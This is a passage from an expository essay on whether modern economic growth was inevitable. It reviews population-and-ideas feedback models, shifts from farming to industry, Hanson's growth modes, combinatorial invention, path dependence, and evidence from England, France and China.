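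- **Rising wages.** Wages go up by 40%. The couple now needs to work only 45 hours, so they have their 30 hours and raise five children. Population grows quickly.
- **Higher wages still.** Further increases make children easier to afford, but each hour with them also costs more in lost pay. In the model these effects cancel, so the couple still spends 30 hours on children.
- **Schooling.** Technology now changes so fast that education pays. Each child takes 12 hours instead of six, and the couple has two or three children.

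Schooling and family size can rise together for a while, because parents escaping poverty have more time for both. This matches the early Industrial Revolution, when Britain's population and income both grew. Later, the demand for education becomes strong enough to reduce births, and population growth stops absorbing the economic gains.

In the model, this process starts without an outside event. When the population is small, technology improves so slowly that schooling does not pay. If a few parents educated their children anyway, progress would speed up too little to make schooling worthwhile for the next generation, and the economy would return to stagnation. But the population keeps growing, and technical progress speeds up with it. Eventually schooling pays even if nobody else's children are educated. Educated people then invent more, which makes schooling pay better still. Attar (2021)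 explains in *Technology, Growth Theory, and the First Industrial Revolution* that the stable state of stagnation gradually disappears through the economy's own development, so the economy does not need a large shock to escape it.

The history of births fits this only partly. Galor (2010), in *Unified Growth Theory and Comparative Development*, places the rise in demand for education in the second phase of industrialisation, which fits the late nineteenth century, when births fell across much of Europe. But French births began to fall in the mid-eighteenth century, nearly a century before those of other western European countries and before France had much industry. Galor (2025), in *Unified Growth Theory*, accepts that this early decline probably had cultural causes and attributes the steep fall after 1870 to technology. Education therefore explains how growth continued better than it explains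 how growth began. The beginning depends on the older loop between population and ideas.

Galor strongly emphasises that loop in his recent restatement. He estimates that population grew 400-fold in the 12,000 years before industrialisation, and he argues that the selection of growth-promoting traits, an idea he developed with Moav, also sped up invention. His wording on inevitability has become more careful. In 2010 he called the transition to growth "an inevitable by-product of the process of development". In 2025 he wrote that improvement in the quality of life has "neither been universal nor inevitable". The two statements are compatible, since the later one introduces a discussion of why some countries escaped stagnation long after others.

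Even if growth was certain to begin, it may not last. The demographic transition ends the loop in which new ideas lead to more people, who then have more ideas. In a version of the model in which ideas become harder to find, Kremer's estimates imply that productivity eventually grows about twice as fast as population, so if population stops growing, productivity growth gradually slows towards zero. Galor reports that birth rates are already below replacement in more than half of the world's countries, though he expects better education to make up for much of the loss.

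### Inventors' pay and the date of the Industrial Revolution

Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) combines the loop with the institutional explanation. In his model, as in Kremer's, more people produce more ideas, but the share of output that societies pay inventors can also change. The calibrated model broadly matches history: technology and population grew for thousands of years while consumption per person hardly did, then consumption per person rose sharply within two centuries. In his simulation, the increase in inventors' share of output was the most important factor in the transition to modern growth.

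In a model of this kind, the loop makes an industrial revolution come eventually, and the rewards for invention determine how long it takes. Population and institutions therefore have different effects, even though this result seems to favour institutions. So the answer to Jones's question is a qualified yes.

Kremer's regression line gives a rough idea of how much the rewards for invention could matter. Projected forward from the population of 1500, it implies an infinite population around 1950, a crude deadline for growth to change character. If everyone had been half as inventive from 1500, the deadline would have been around 2400. A society that discouraged invention could therefore have delayed modern growth by centuries, but not indefinitely.

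Nobody recorded what share of output inventors received in 1300, or even 1700, so the importance of that share in the simulation depends heavily on the rest of the model. The British evidence is also mixed. Attar notes that patents increased rapidly after 1760, but inventors in many leading industries seldom used them. Some worked for fame or the public good, and one London society awarded 6,200 prizes between 1754 and 1784.

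The reason inventors' pay rose also matters. If merchants who had grown rich from trade demanded better protection for their property, as Acemoglu and his co-authors argue, the rise was partly a result of earlier growth. If it depended on who won a war or a rebellion, the loop still explains why modern growth came at all, but accidents explain why some people had railways and vaccines by 1900.

### Why China was not first

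In this view, history still has a large effect on when a country makes the transition. Galor (2010) lists factors that can speed it up or delay it, including the country's protection of inventors, its religion, its natural resources, the availability of schools, and the power of interest groups to block new techniques. He also argues that trade led industrial countries to specialise in goods that required skill, which encouraged schooling and smaller families, while their trading partners specialised in goods made by unskilled workers, which delayed those changes.

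China is the obvious difficulty for this view. If more people produce more ideas, China should have been ahead of Europe. In Kremer's data, China had 160 million people in 1600 and 330 million in 1800, while all of Europe had 100 million and 180 million.

Kremer's main reply is that ideas spread between countries. Belgium is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere, not because Belgians invented most of what they use. The loop therefore applies to all the people who can eventually learn from one another, and before 1500 that meant most of the Old World. Europeans used paper, the compass and gunpowder, all of which came from China. On this reading, Chinese inventors helped to bring about an industrial revolution that happened to start in Britain.

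He also allows inventiveness to differ between countries. Suppose people with higher incomes invent more, and two countries have the same land and technology, but one has twice as many people because its families have more children at any given income. Its income per person is about 21% lower when *α* is one third. If inventiveness rises with the cube of income, each person there invents half as much, so the two countries produce the same number of ideas. If income has an even stronger effect, the larger country produces fewer. But when population grows *because* technology has improved, income per person does not fall, so the world still produces more ideas over time.

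A European lead of less than two to one in inventions per person would have been enough to offset China's larger population. Britain's lead over the rest of Europe is harder to explain, since Britain had only about ten million people in 1800. For that, the theory has to rely on the local conditions in Galor's list.

These replies protect the theory but make it harder to test. If the loop applies only to the connected world, there is just one case to observe, apart from a few isolated regions. And if institutions could keep hundreds of millions of people from inventing much for centuries, they might have done so everywhere at once.

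Tasmania's lost bone tools point to another way the loop could fail. Kremer mentions that if people forget techniques as well as invent them, a small population can stagnate or die out. He doubts that this matters much for the world as a whole, and by 1500 it probably didn't. Using the slope of his regression line and an *α* of 0.5, the world's 425 million people were then inventing fast enough to offset a productivity loss of about 10% per century. The four million people alive in 10,000 BC could have offset a loss of only about 0.1% per century. Modern growth may therefore have been close to inevitable by 1500 without having been inevitable in 10,000 BC.

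## The view that growth shifts between separate regimes

Kremer explains modern growth with a single feedback loop between population and ideas that sped up over thousands of years. Other economists think growth changed pace when a new way of producing goods replaced an old one. Such a change can look abrupt without a sudden cause. A technique may improve steadily for centuries without affecting output, because nobody uses it until it becomes cheaper than the alternative.

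### Farms and factories

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, describe an economy that can make the same good in two ways. Farms use land, labour and capital (animals, tools and buildings). Factories use only labour and capital, so they can expand without running out of land. Hansen and Prescott name the farm technology after Malthus and the factory technology after the economist Robert Solow, whose model of modern growth leaves out land. With the numbers they chose, output is

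farms: *A_M* × *K*^0.1 × *L*^0.6 × *Z*^0.3

factories: *A_S* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6

where *K* is capital, *L* labour, *Z* land, and *A_M* and *A_S* are the productivity of each technology. Farm productivity grows by 3.2% per 35-year generation and factory productivity by 52%, or about 0.09% and 1.2% a year. The farm rate fits English population growth of about 0.3% a year before 1800, and the factory rate fits the growth of rich countries after the Second World War.

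At first, factories are so unproductive that nobody opens one. A factory has to pay workers and owners of capital at least what they could earn from farming. If *w* is the wage and *r* the return on capital, it makes a profit only when

*A_S* > (*r*/0.4)^0.4 × (*w*/0.6)^0.6

The right-hand side is the threshold that factory productivity has to exceed. Better farming would normally raise wages, and the threshold with them. But Malthusian population growth brings wages back down, so the threshold doesn't change in the long run. Factory productivity keeps rising and eventually exceeds it.

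The date of the switch depends on how far factory productivity starts below the level needed for it. If factories start at a quarter of that level, they take ln(4)/ln(1.518), or 3.3 generations, to reach it, which is about 116 years. If they start at a hundredth, they take about 386 years. Income per person stays flat until the switch. Within three generations after it, less than 1% of workers and capital remain on farms, and the growth rate of income per person is rising towards 2% a year, even though productivity growth has not accelerated in either technology.

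Hansen and Prescott prove that the switch is inevitable as long as factory productivity keeps growing, however slowly. They leave out institutions that could stop people from adopting new techniques, but they acknowledge that bad policy could hold factory productivity down and so affect when "(if ever)" an industrial revolution occurs.

Mokyr and Voth, in *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700–1870*, object that the result depends entirely on the assumed rates of productivity growth. This is a serious problem, because nobody can measure the productivity of an unused technology. If factory productivity had always grown by 52% a generation, a thousand years before the switch it would have been about 150,000 times too low to make a profit. It is also unclear why factory productivity would have grown before anyone ran a factory, since people learn much of what they know about production by doing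 it.

There are also historical reasons to doubt the model. Mokyr and Voth point out that, by some measures, farming and industry became more productive at similar rates when growth began to accelerate. Because the model treats the whole world as one economy, it cannot explain why Britain industrialised first. It correctly implies that land should lose value relative to output, and the value of American farmland fell from 88% of a year's output in 1870 to 9% in 1990. But any theory in which farming becomes a smaller part of the economy would also imply this decline.

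In *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020) later applied the model to English data from 1245 to 1845. Their work largely confirms the objection, because they chose the factory productivity figures so that the first factories would open in 1745. They also slowed factory progress to about 0.4% a year (10% per 25 years) until 1870, because faster progress would have made population growth start falling too early.

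The English data are more informative about the hurdle. Farm productivity peaked in the fifteenth century, when farming paid so well that factories would have needed to be far more productive to compete. Hansen and colleagues conclude that an industrial revolution could not realistically have come much before the eighteenth century. In another simulation, they let farm productivity keep growing after 1445 instead of falling as it did. Factories still open in 1745, because population growth brings the hurdle back down. The hurdle therefore doesn't depend much on how farm productivity changed after 1445, but the date factories open still depends on a factory productivity series that nobody observed.

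### Hunting, farming and industry

Hansen and Prescott's model contains only one switch. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), fits a model with several switches to two million years of world output. Hanson uses 54 estimates, mostly from DeLong's series, and replaces the oldest population figures with newer ones. Because DeLong derived early incomes from population, the older output estimates mostly reflect guesses about population.

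Hanson describes history as a sequence of modes, each of which grows exponentially. He combines the output *x* of an old mode with the output *y* of a new one as

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

If *a* is 1, this is the sum of the two. If *a* is large, the bigger mode determines almost all of the result, and the economy's growth rate changes sharply when the new mode overtakes the old. If *a* is close to zero, the change is very gradual. The table shows his preferred fit, with his results converted from numbers of doublings.

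| Mode | Doubling time | Date it began to dominate | Growth of output due to the mode | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold | about 160-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 190-fold | about 240-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 590-fold | about 150-fold |

The speed-up for hunting compares it with the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years.

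The fitted value of *a* is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques improved farming. With his figures, industry's share in determining the growth rate takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%, so growth does not jump around 1800 even in this account of separate modes.

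To estimate how fast the world economy would grow after another transition, Hanson divides industry's doubling time by each of the past speed-ups, which gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of the final version, he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century.

These three figures are close together, but three cases cannot support a precise forecast. Suppose that past and future speed-ups, measured in doublings, are random draws from one bell curve. Based only on the two transitions between economic modes, the next doubling time has a 95% probability of falling between about 85 minutes and seven years, and seven years would be no speed-up at all. Adding the comparison with animal brains narrows the range to between three and a half days and seven weeks. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from counting the evolution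 of brains as an earlier stage of economic growth.

The forecast also depends on the formula. A plain sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It divides the modern era into a mode that doubles every 58 years and one that doubles every 15. The doubling time of the next mode could then be anything from under three weeks to four years.

Some economists doubt that growth within a regime is exponential. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for constant amounts across countries and periods. If they are right, growth still has regimes, but they differ from the ones Hanson found, and percentage growth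 slows within each one. In Hansen and Prescott's model, factories would still eventually pass a fixed productivity threshold, but percentage growth would then gradually decline instead of settling at 2% a year.

Hanson's dates for the next transition are even less reliable than his doubling times. If the industrial mode had ended after as much growth as the hunting or farming mode produced, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996, before he finished the paper. Other versions of the calculation give dates between 2067 and 2120.

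When Hanson fitted his formulas only to data up to 1900, the sum of four exponentials implied that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, compared with 37-fold in DeLong's series. Hanson's preferred version implied only 22-fold growth. Fitted to all the data, that version implies growth of about 5.5% a year around 2020, and rising. Actual growth in the 2010s was 3% to 4% a year, and DeLong's allowance for new kinds of goods would add less than one percentage point.

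Hanson has also proposed a test of his model against the distant past. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that growth should have accelerated smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without the sudden revolution in human behaviour that many scholars place 50,000 years ago. He cites evidence that people made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought. This evidence counts against a sudden revolution, but it fits continuous acceleration as well as it fits Hanson's model.

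Hanson's curves cannot show whether different mechanisms drove growth in each mode. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) thinks a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. In the comments on his post, he points out that nomadic people could hardly accumulate capital, that farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, and that organised research contributed almost nothing before industrialisation.

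Paul Christiano, a researcher who defends continuous acceleration, replied that a long list of differences makes a jump harder to explain, because something must have made them all change together. Garfinkel answered that some of the changes probably caused others. That is plausible, but it does not yet explain when such chain reactions start. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the economist David Roodman added that he had seen no simple theory that generates repeated jumps, and that Hanson did not formally test how well his curves fit.

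### New goods from old ones

A long flat period followed by a sudden rise can also come from a process that never changes. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, start from the idea that people invent by tinkering with what they already have. Putting an engine on a glider, for example, produced the aeroplane. If *M_t* is the number of kinds of goods at time *t*, then

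*M_(t+1)* − *M_t* = *P* × [*α₁*C(*M_t*, 1) + *α₂*C(*M_t*, 2) + *α₃*C(*M_t*, 3) + *α₄*C(*M_t*, 4)]

Here C(*M_t*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* goods from those that exist. *P* reflects how likely tinkering is to succeed in general, and the *α* values get smaller because larger combinations work less often. Koppl and colleagues ignore combinations of more than four goods.

Ten goods can form 45 pairs and 210 groups of four, while a hundred can form 4,950 pairs and 3.9 million groups of four. Once groups of four produce most new goods, doubling the number of goods makes new ones appear about 16 times as fast, so the next doubling takes an eighth as long, compared with half as long in Kremer's loop. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next three take about 125, 16 and 2 years. The combinatorial curve therefore looks much more like a shift between regimes than Kremer's does, although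 the same mechanism operates throughout.

Koppl and colleagues attribute the time and place of the Industrial Revolution largely to accident. They argue that it could have started elsewhere and needed no special British culture, institutions or genes. In their model, bad rulers only reduce *P*. They retell a Roman story in which an emperor has the inventor of unbreakable glass killed so that the invention will not make gold worthless. Such acts delay growth, but in the model even a very low *P* leads to a take-off "with probability one".

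That certainty depends on people never losing techniques faster than they invent them. This always holds in the equation, which can only add goods. In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) study a related equation in which a fixed fraction of goods also disappears at each step. In one example, an economy starts with two goods, and each possible combination has a 1% chance of yielding a new good at each step. Without losses, the number of goods explodes after 85 steps. If 0.4% of goods disappear at each step, the explosion comes after 167 steps. If more than 0.5% disappear, the number of goods falls towards zero.

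In earlier simulations that Cortês and colleagues cite, chance can determine whether explosion or extinction occurs near that threshold. As with Kremer's loop, growth is therefore inevitable only for societies that are large or well connected enough to keep most of what they know.

The connection between new goods and living standards is another weakness. Koppl and colleagues assume that doubling the number of kinds of goods doubles the output of the same labour and capital. Their formula for output contains no land, and they take population from historical estimates instead of deriving it from income. In their equations, population growth therefore cannot use up the gains from new goods, and Koppl and colleagues rely on a verbal argument to claim that it did so before 1800.

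Nothing in the equation slows growth, either. Cortês and colleagues give an extreme case in which every possible combination works. Starting with two goods, the economy has 3, then 7, then 127, and then about 10^38. Limiting combinations to four goods makes the explosion milder but does not stop it. The evidence that productivity rises by constant amounts within long periods counts against such explosive growth.

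### Warning signs and further shifts

Someone could predict the switch in Hansen and Prescott's model from the cost of running a factory, but not from total output alone. Factory productivity grows 52% a generation, so a factory whose costs are 50% higher than its revenue is about one generation from making a profit. After the switch, growth settles at a constant rate, and another shift would require a third technology. Nothing in the model implies that one will appear or rules it out.

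In Hanson's account, the warning sign of a new growth mode is a small part of the economy that already grows at that mode's pace. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. But Hanson notes that fast-growing activities almost always slow down when they reach the limits of the economy around them, so this sign would produce many false alarms.

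People watching total output would have very little warning of a new growth mode. Hanson gives an example in which the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks and first becomes noticeable in 2041, a date he picked for illustration. In that year the growth rate is 6% higher than before, for example 4.24% instead of 4%. The year before, it is less than 0.4% higher. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

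Hanson's case for another such shift rests on analogy, and he accepts that the economy may be approaching fundamental limits. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls his extrapolation a reasonable best guess but finds no strong reason why growth modes should follow a pattern. Roodman points out that by the same logic, the mode after next could arrive within days, with the economy doubling in seconds. Physical limits would presumably prevent that, so the pattern must break at some point. Two or three past transitions cannot show whether it will break before or after the next one.

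Growth explodes with more warning in the basic combinatorial model, because each doubling takes clearly less time than the last. But Cortês and colleagues also study a version in which people mostly improve single goods and only rarely combine them. Growth then stays at almost exactly 1% per step for about 200 steps before it explodes, with "essentially no warning". With their numbers, growth is still only about 1.03% per step some 35 steps before combinations begin to take over, an increase too small to detect in historical data. Koppl and colleagues decline to predict whether another explosion lies ahead.

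## The view that modern growth depended on chance and the order of events

Koppl and his co-authors think accident decided where and when the Industrial Revolution happened, but that it was bound to happen somewhere. Other scholars give accident a larger role, arguing that an early event can change the odds of later events, so a different plague or a few worse harvests might have left the world with a permanently different economy.

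### How early luck becomes permanent

The simplest model of this is the urn described earlier, which starts with one maroon and one brown ball and in which each drawn ball goes back with another of its colour. If the first draw is maroon, the chance of drawing maroon next rises from 50% to 67%. A second maroon draw raises it to 75%. The hundredth draw changes the chance by less than one percentage point, because the urn already holds 101 balls.

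Before the first draw, every final share of maroon is equally likely. After one maroon draw, maroon has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority, and after three in a row it has a 94% chance. Once the urn holds 600 maroon balls and 400 brown, the final share of maroon has a 95% chance of being between 57% and 63%. Someone who saw only the final urn might look for an advantage that maroon balls never had.

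*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes a market in which the order of customers' arrival matters, unlike the order of draws in this urn. Customers arrive one at a time and choose between two new technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies have increasing returns, so each gets better as more people use it.

Suppose customers choosing between technologies A and B abandon their favourite once its rival is ten users ahead. If ten customers who prefer A happen to arrive first, everyone after them chooses A, including those who prefer B. If the same people arrive in a different order, with ten who prefer B first, B wins. If the two groups alternate, neither technology gets far enough ahead to win. When customers arrive at random, the market locks in to one technology after 100 customers on average. An advantage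 improves a technology's odds but doesn't guarantee that it wins. If customers who prefer A switch only once B is 30 users ahead, while those who prefer B still switch once A is ten ahead, A wins three times in four.

With diminishing returns, the effects of early luck fade. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites, so later customers turn towards alternatives. In Arthur's model, two competing technologies with diminishing returns end up with predictable market shares.

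The standard historical example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, when rival layouts were also on sale. Touch typing then developed on QWERTY machines. Employers bought the keyboard that typists knew, which led more typists to learn it. Because rearranging a machine's keys was cheap and retraining typists was not, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too between 1895 and 1905.

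David thinks the industry settled on the wrong keyboard layout, QWERTY. He cites US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which retraining typists on a newer layout paid for itself within ten days of work. Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, replies that critics have seriously contested the facts of this and similar examples. But the outcome could have depended on early events even if QWERTY is as good as any other layout. David later made a similar point in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, where he argued that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a market to fail.

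The dispute over the keyboards' quality matters more when we apply the idea to economic growth. If chance only decided between keyboards of roughly equal quality, we would learn little from that about whether it could keep people poor, because people had far more to gain from escaping poverty than from typing faster.

### A poor stable state and a rich one

In a theory where growth depends on luck, something must keep a poor economy poor and a rich one rich. Becker, Murphy and Tamura (1990), in *Human Capital, Fertility, and Economic Growth*, attribute this persistence to parents' choices between having more children and educating them better. It takes educated people to educate others, so the return on education is low where education is scarce and rises as it spreads. In a society with little education, parents do better to have many children and invest little in each. In an educated society,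 the return is high and time spent on children costs more in lost wages, so parents have few children and invest a lot in each. Both patterns persist because the education children receive shapes the choices they face as parents.

Some invented numbers show how a shock could move a society from one pattern to the other. Let *h* be the average years of schooling in one generation, and suppose that the next generation receives

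4 + 1.5 × (*h* − 4)

years, but never less than zero or more than 12. With no schooling, society stays at zero, and with 12 years it stays at 12. Four years is the threshold between them. If some event, such as a religious movement that teaches everyone to read, raises schooling from zero to three years, the next generations get 2.5, 1.75, 0.6 and then none. If it raises schooling to five years, they get 5.5, 6.25, 7.4 and so on up to 12.

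The order of events matters here too. Suppose the movement adds five years of schooling and a war destroys two. If the war comes first, there is no schooling to destroy, and the movement later raises schooling above the threshold. If the war comes a generation after the movement, it cuts schooling from 5.5 years to 3.5, which is below the threshold, and schooling then falls back to zero.

Becker and colleagues conclude that "history and luck are critical determinants" of a country's growth. Galor and Weil's model also has a poor stable state, but population growth gradually removes it. So the two theories disagree about whether stagnation would have ended without a large shock.

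Luck can also affect growth through investment. Mokyr and Voth describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti in which new technology is productive but expensive to set up. Poor savers avoid it because they cannot afford to put all their money into one risky project. If the first few projects happen to succeed, people become rich enough to spread their money over many more, and growth continues. Two economies that start out identical can therefore grow differently. Mokyr and Voth doubt that this explains the Industrial Revolution, because even the largest textile mills were fairly small investments and British entrepreneurs often had money in several businesses.

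### The Black Death in western and eastern Europe

Shocks can change laws and the balance of power as well as schooling or savings. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, argues that small or chance events can have large political consequences, and that a course of action can be almost impossible to reverse once a society has begun it. Acemoglu and James Robinson, who helped develop the Atlantic trade theory, call a large shock that upsets existing arrangements a "critical juncture". In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), they argue that small differences between societies at such a moment can send them in opposite directions.

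Their main example is the Black Death. Before it, peasants in much of western and eastern Europe owed their lords unpaid labour. The plague made workers scarce, so peasants could demand better terms because other lords would want their labour. But scarcity also gave lords more reason to stop peasants from leaving.

England's Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level in 1351, and a peasant revolt failed in 1381, but lords kept competing for workers and serfdom had largely disappeared by about 1500. East of the river Elbe, lords were somewhat stronger and towns were fewer and weaker, so peasants had fewer places to escape to. Lords there enlarged their estates, and by 1600 many peasants owed several days of unpaid work a week and could not legally leave. The theory implies that eastern peasants would have gained too if eastern towns had grown strong before the plague instead of after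 it.

Small early differences between western and eastern Europe would explain why the plague had opposite effects in the two regions, which a theory based only on the number of workers cannot do. But eastern serfdom became much harsher in the sixteenth century, more than 150 years after the plague, when western cities were buying large amounts of eastern grain. That trade gave lords a new reason to demand unpaid labour, so the plague may not have been the decisive moment. It is also easy to find a small difference that seems to have mattered once we know how two regions turned out.

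### Was England simply lucky?

*Industrial Revolution in England and France* (Crafts, 1975), an early version of an article published in 1977, argues that there may be no special reason why England industrialised before France, though economic historians have proposed dozens. If invention is partly a matter of chance, the country less likely to industrialise first will sometimes do so. Walsall, a minor football club, once beat Arsenal 2–0 in a cup tie, but that result does not show that Walsall had the better team. Historians have only one Industrial Revolution to study, so they cannot observe how often England would have come first.

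Crafts concentrates on the spinning jenny and the water frame, the two inventions that started the mechanisation of cotton spinning. He cites research showing that French inventors came close to inventing the jenny first at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. Once England had the machines, each improvement made the next more likely, so its clear lead in 1790 is poor evidence that it had better prospects in 1740. France's later record is also a poor guide to its earlier prospects, because French industry by then faced British competition and long wars.

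Crafts reproduces estimates by the economic historian Walt Rostow that show similar growth in France and Britain. Between 1700 and 1780, total production grew by 69% in France and 67% in Britain, and income per person grew by 27% and 29% respectively. But in 1780 Britain used about 0.8 pounds of cotton per person, compared with 0.4 in France, and its foreign trade per person was three times as large. These differences make it hard to treat the two countries as evenly matched, though they do not prove that Britain was more likely to invent the spinning jenny.

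Crafts also goes slightly too far when he says that England's being first tells us nothing about its chances. Suppose we start out thinking that England's chance of beating France was either 50% or 80%, and that both are equally likely. England's success should then raise our confidence in the 80% figure from 50% to 62%. This is weak evidence that England had an advantage, but historians need other evidence to identify what the advantage was.

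In his *Keynes Lecture in Economics*, Allen (2009) argues that Britain's unusual wages and prices were a major reason why it industrialized first. For example, a machine that costs £10 a year and saves 200 days of work pays only where workers earn more than a shilling a day. High wages therefore gave British inventors a larger market for labour-saving machines. This is compatible with Crafts's view if high wages improved Britain's odds without making success certain. In *Industrialization*, Crafts (2014) himself discusses advantages that favoured British productivity growth.

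Voigtländer and Voth (2006), in *Why England?*, tried to estimate the odds with a model. In the model, good harvests raise incomes, and people spend part of the gain on manufactured goods. Manufacturers then use more machines, and craftsmen find small improvements as they work with them, which raises productivity further. Voigtländer and Voth started the model with English conditions in 1700 and ran it 1,000 times. Each run covered 150 years and had different random harvests.

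The results varied widely. England's actual performance was in the better half of the range, helped by several good harvests in the 1740s. In many runs, its income in 1850 was as much as a third lower. With French conditions, manufacturing employed an average of 36.5% of workers by 1850, against about 49% in the typical English run. France had a less than 25% chance of industrialising faster than Britain. China had almost no chance of doing so, since even its best run was worse than England's actual record.

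To find out which English conditions mattered, Voigtländer and Voth changed them one at a time. The table gives the median results.

| Simulation of England, 1700–1850 | Yearly growth of income per person | Workers in manufacturing in 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| English conditions | 0.34% | 49.1% |
| No support for the poor | 0.33% | 48.4% |
| Chinese income and industry in 1700 | 0.13% | 28.2% |
| Chinese birth rates | −0.15% | 4.6% |

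Birth rates have by far the largest effect. The English married later and had fewer children when times were bad, which kept incomes fairly high and left money for manufactured goods. In the Chinese version, births stay at 4% of the population a year however poor people become, and only the death rate changes. Voigtländer and Voth add that southern and eastern Europe, where late marriage was least common, also industrialised late. This is an alternative to serfdom as an explanation for the east's delay.

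The Chinese result is less certain than the simulations suggest. The birth rate comes from the period just before China's demographic transition, long after 1700, and in the model it does not fall in hard times. The French figure probably understates the role of chance, because only the harvests are random. Adding lucky inventions and lost wars would widen the range of outcomes for both countries and probably bring France's chances closer to even.

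The simulations also begin in 1700, when England was already richer than France or China and its people already married late. If those differences came partly from the Black Death, as Voigtländer and Voth's later work suggests for income, then much of the effect of chance came before the simulations begin. Starting in 1700 is a little like first looking at the urn when it holds 600 maroon balls and 400 brown.

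### Many routes to growth

Someone who thinks growth was inevitable can accept nearly all of this. They can grant that chance may have decided where and when growth began, but hold that many routes led to it. Crafts separates the question "why England?" from "why the eighteenth century?" and allows that by 1700 it may have been almost certain that someone in Europe would make the decisive inventions within a hundred years. Broadberry (2011) notes that theorists and historians still disagree about whether to study the world or particular countries, and about the role of contingency.

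An outcome can be inevitable even with increasing returns. Page describes an urn of brown and maroon balls in which drawing a colour makes that colour more likely next time, but drawing brown adds many more balls than drawing maroon. Someone eventually draws a brown ball, and the urn ends up almost entirely brown regardless of the earlier draws. Modern growth may be like the brown balls, since a growing economy can feed more people, equip larger armies and attract imitators.

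Even if a model has two stable states, one poor and one growing, it does not follow that the world could have stayed poor forever. Suppose that in each generation, a stagnant economy has a 1 in 200 chance of a shock large enough to start growth, and a growing economy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of one large enough to end it. The average wait for growth is 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, but in the long run the economy spends 98% of its time growing, wherever it started. This assumes that the odds stay constant.

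The best test of the two views would be to observe several large societies that had no contact with one another. If many routes lead to growth, most of them should eventually industrialise on their own, at different dates. If growth needed a rare sequence of events, most should stagnate indefinitely, even with similar resources and knowledge. In the earlier example of ten regions, each with a one in a thousand chance a year, the second region would on average follow about 110 years after the first without any help. British machines and engineers reached other countries much sooner, so nobody can know which of them would have industrialised alone.

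Song China comes closest to an independent case, and it fits both views. Its ironworks and textile machines show that people outside Europe could get most of the way to industrialising. But China did not industrialise on its own in the five centuries after the Mongol conquest, which is what we would expect if the order of events mattered.

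## How strongly population responded to income

The Malthusian explanation depends on how much faster population grew when incomes rose. Several earlier examples used a population response *δ* of 0.06, but the most thorough estimates for England are less than a sixth as large. With a response this weak, population growth would have taken centuries to erase a gain in income.

### Wages, plague and productivity in England

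Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity together with the response of population to income, using data from the 1250s to the 1860s. They measured wages by what unskilled building workers could buy with a day's pay. Their population figures before 1540 come from village and manor records. Clark had turned those records into national totals by assuming how productivity had changed, so Bouscasse and his co-authors used only the trend in the records.

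Their simplest version applies the earlier formula for diminishing returns to wages. In logarithms, it is

ln *w* = constant + ln *A* − *α* ln *L*

where *w* is the wage. Anyone who knows *w*, the number of workers *L* and the slope *α* can calculate changes in productivity *A*. The slope is hard to find because wages also affect population. The Black Death helps because it killed people for reasons that had little to do with wages. Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s, leaving out the 1350s because Parliament was then trying to hold wages down. They get a slope of 0.70, so losing 10% of workers raises wages by about 8%.

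They then add capital and random plagues, and make population growth depend on income in the previous decade. In the fullest version, land can also become less important after 1760. The table shows how these changes affect their estimates.

| Version | Productivity growth per decade before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
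| With capital and a declining role for land | 0% | 2% | 5% |

All three versions show no productivity growth before 1600 and some afterwards. They differ widely after 1810 because they define productivity differently. In 1560, most energy in England and Wales came from people, draught animals and firewood, all of which needed land. By 1850, 92% came from coal. Rents rose only modestly after 1760 while population and capital grew very fast, which suggests that land had become less of a constraint on production. In the fullest version, the exponent on land falls from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860, which accounts for much of the growth that the simpler versions show as higher productivity.

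The results change little with other wage series or other medieval population figures. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500, whereas Clark estimates that it was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Part of the difference comes from an error in Clark's 2010 series, since corrected, that made productivity seem to drop by about a fifth between 1540 and 1550.

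A remaining weakness is that the method assumes employers paid workers what an extra worker added to output. If employers slowly lost the power to pay workers less than that, the method would count the resulting wage rises as productivity growth.

### How long a gain in income lasted

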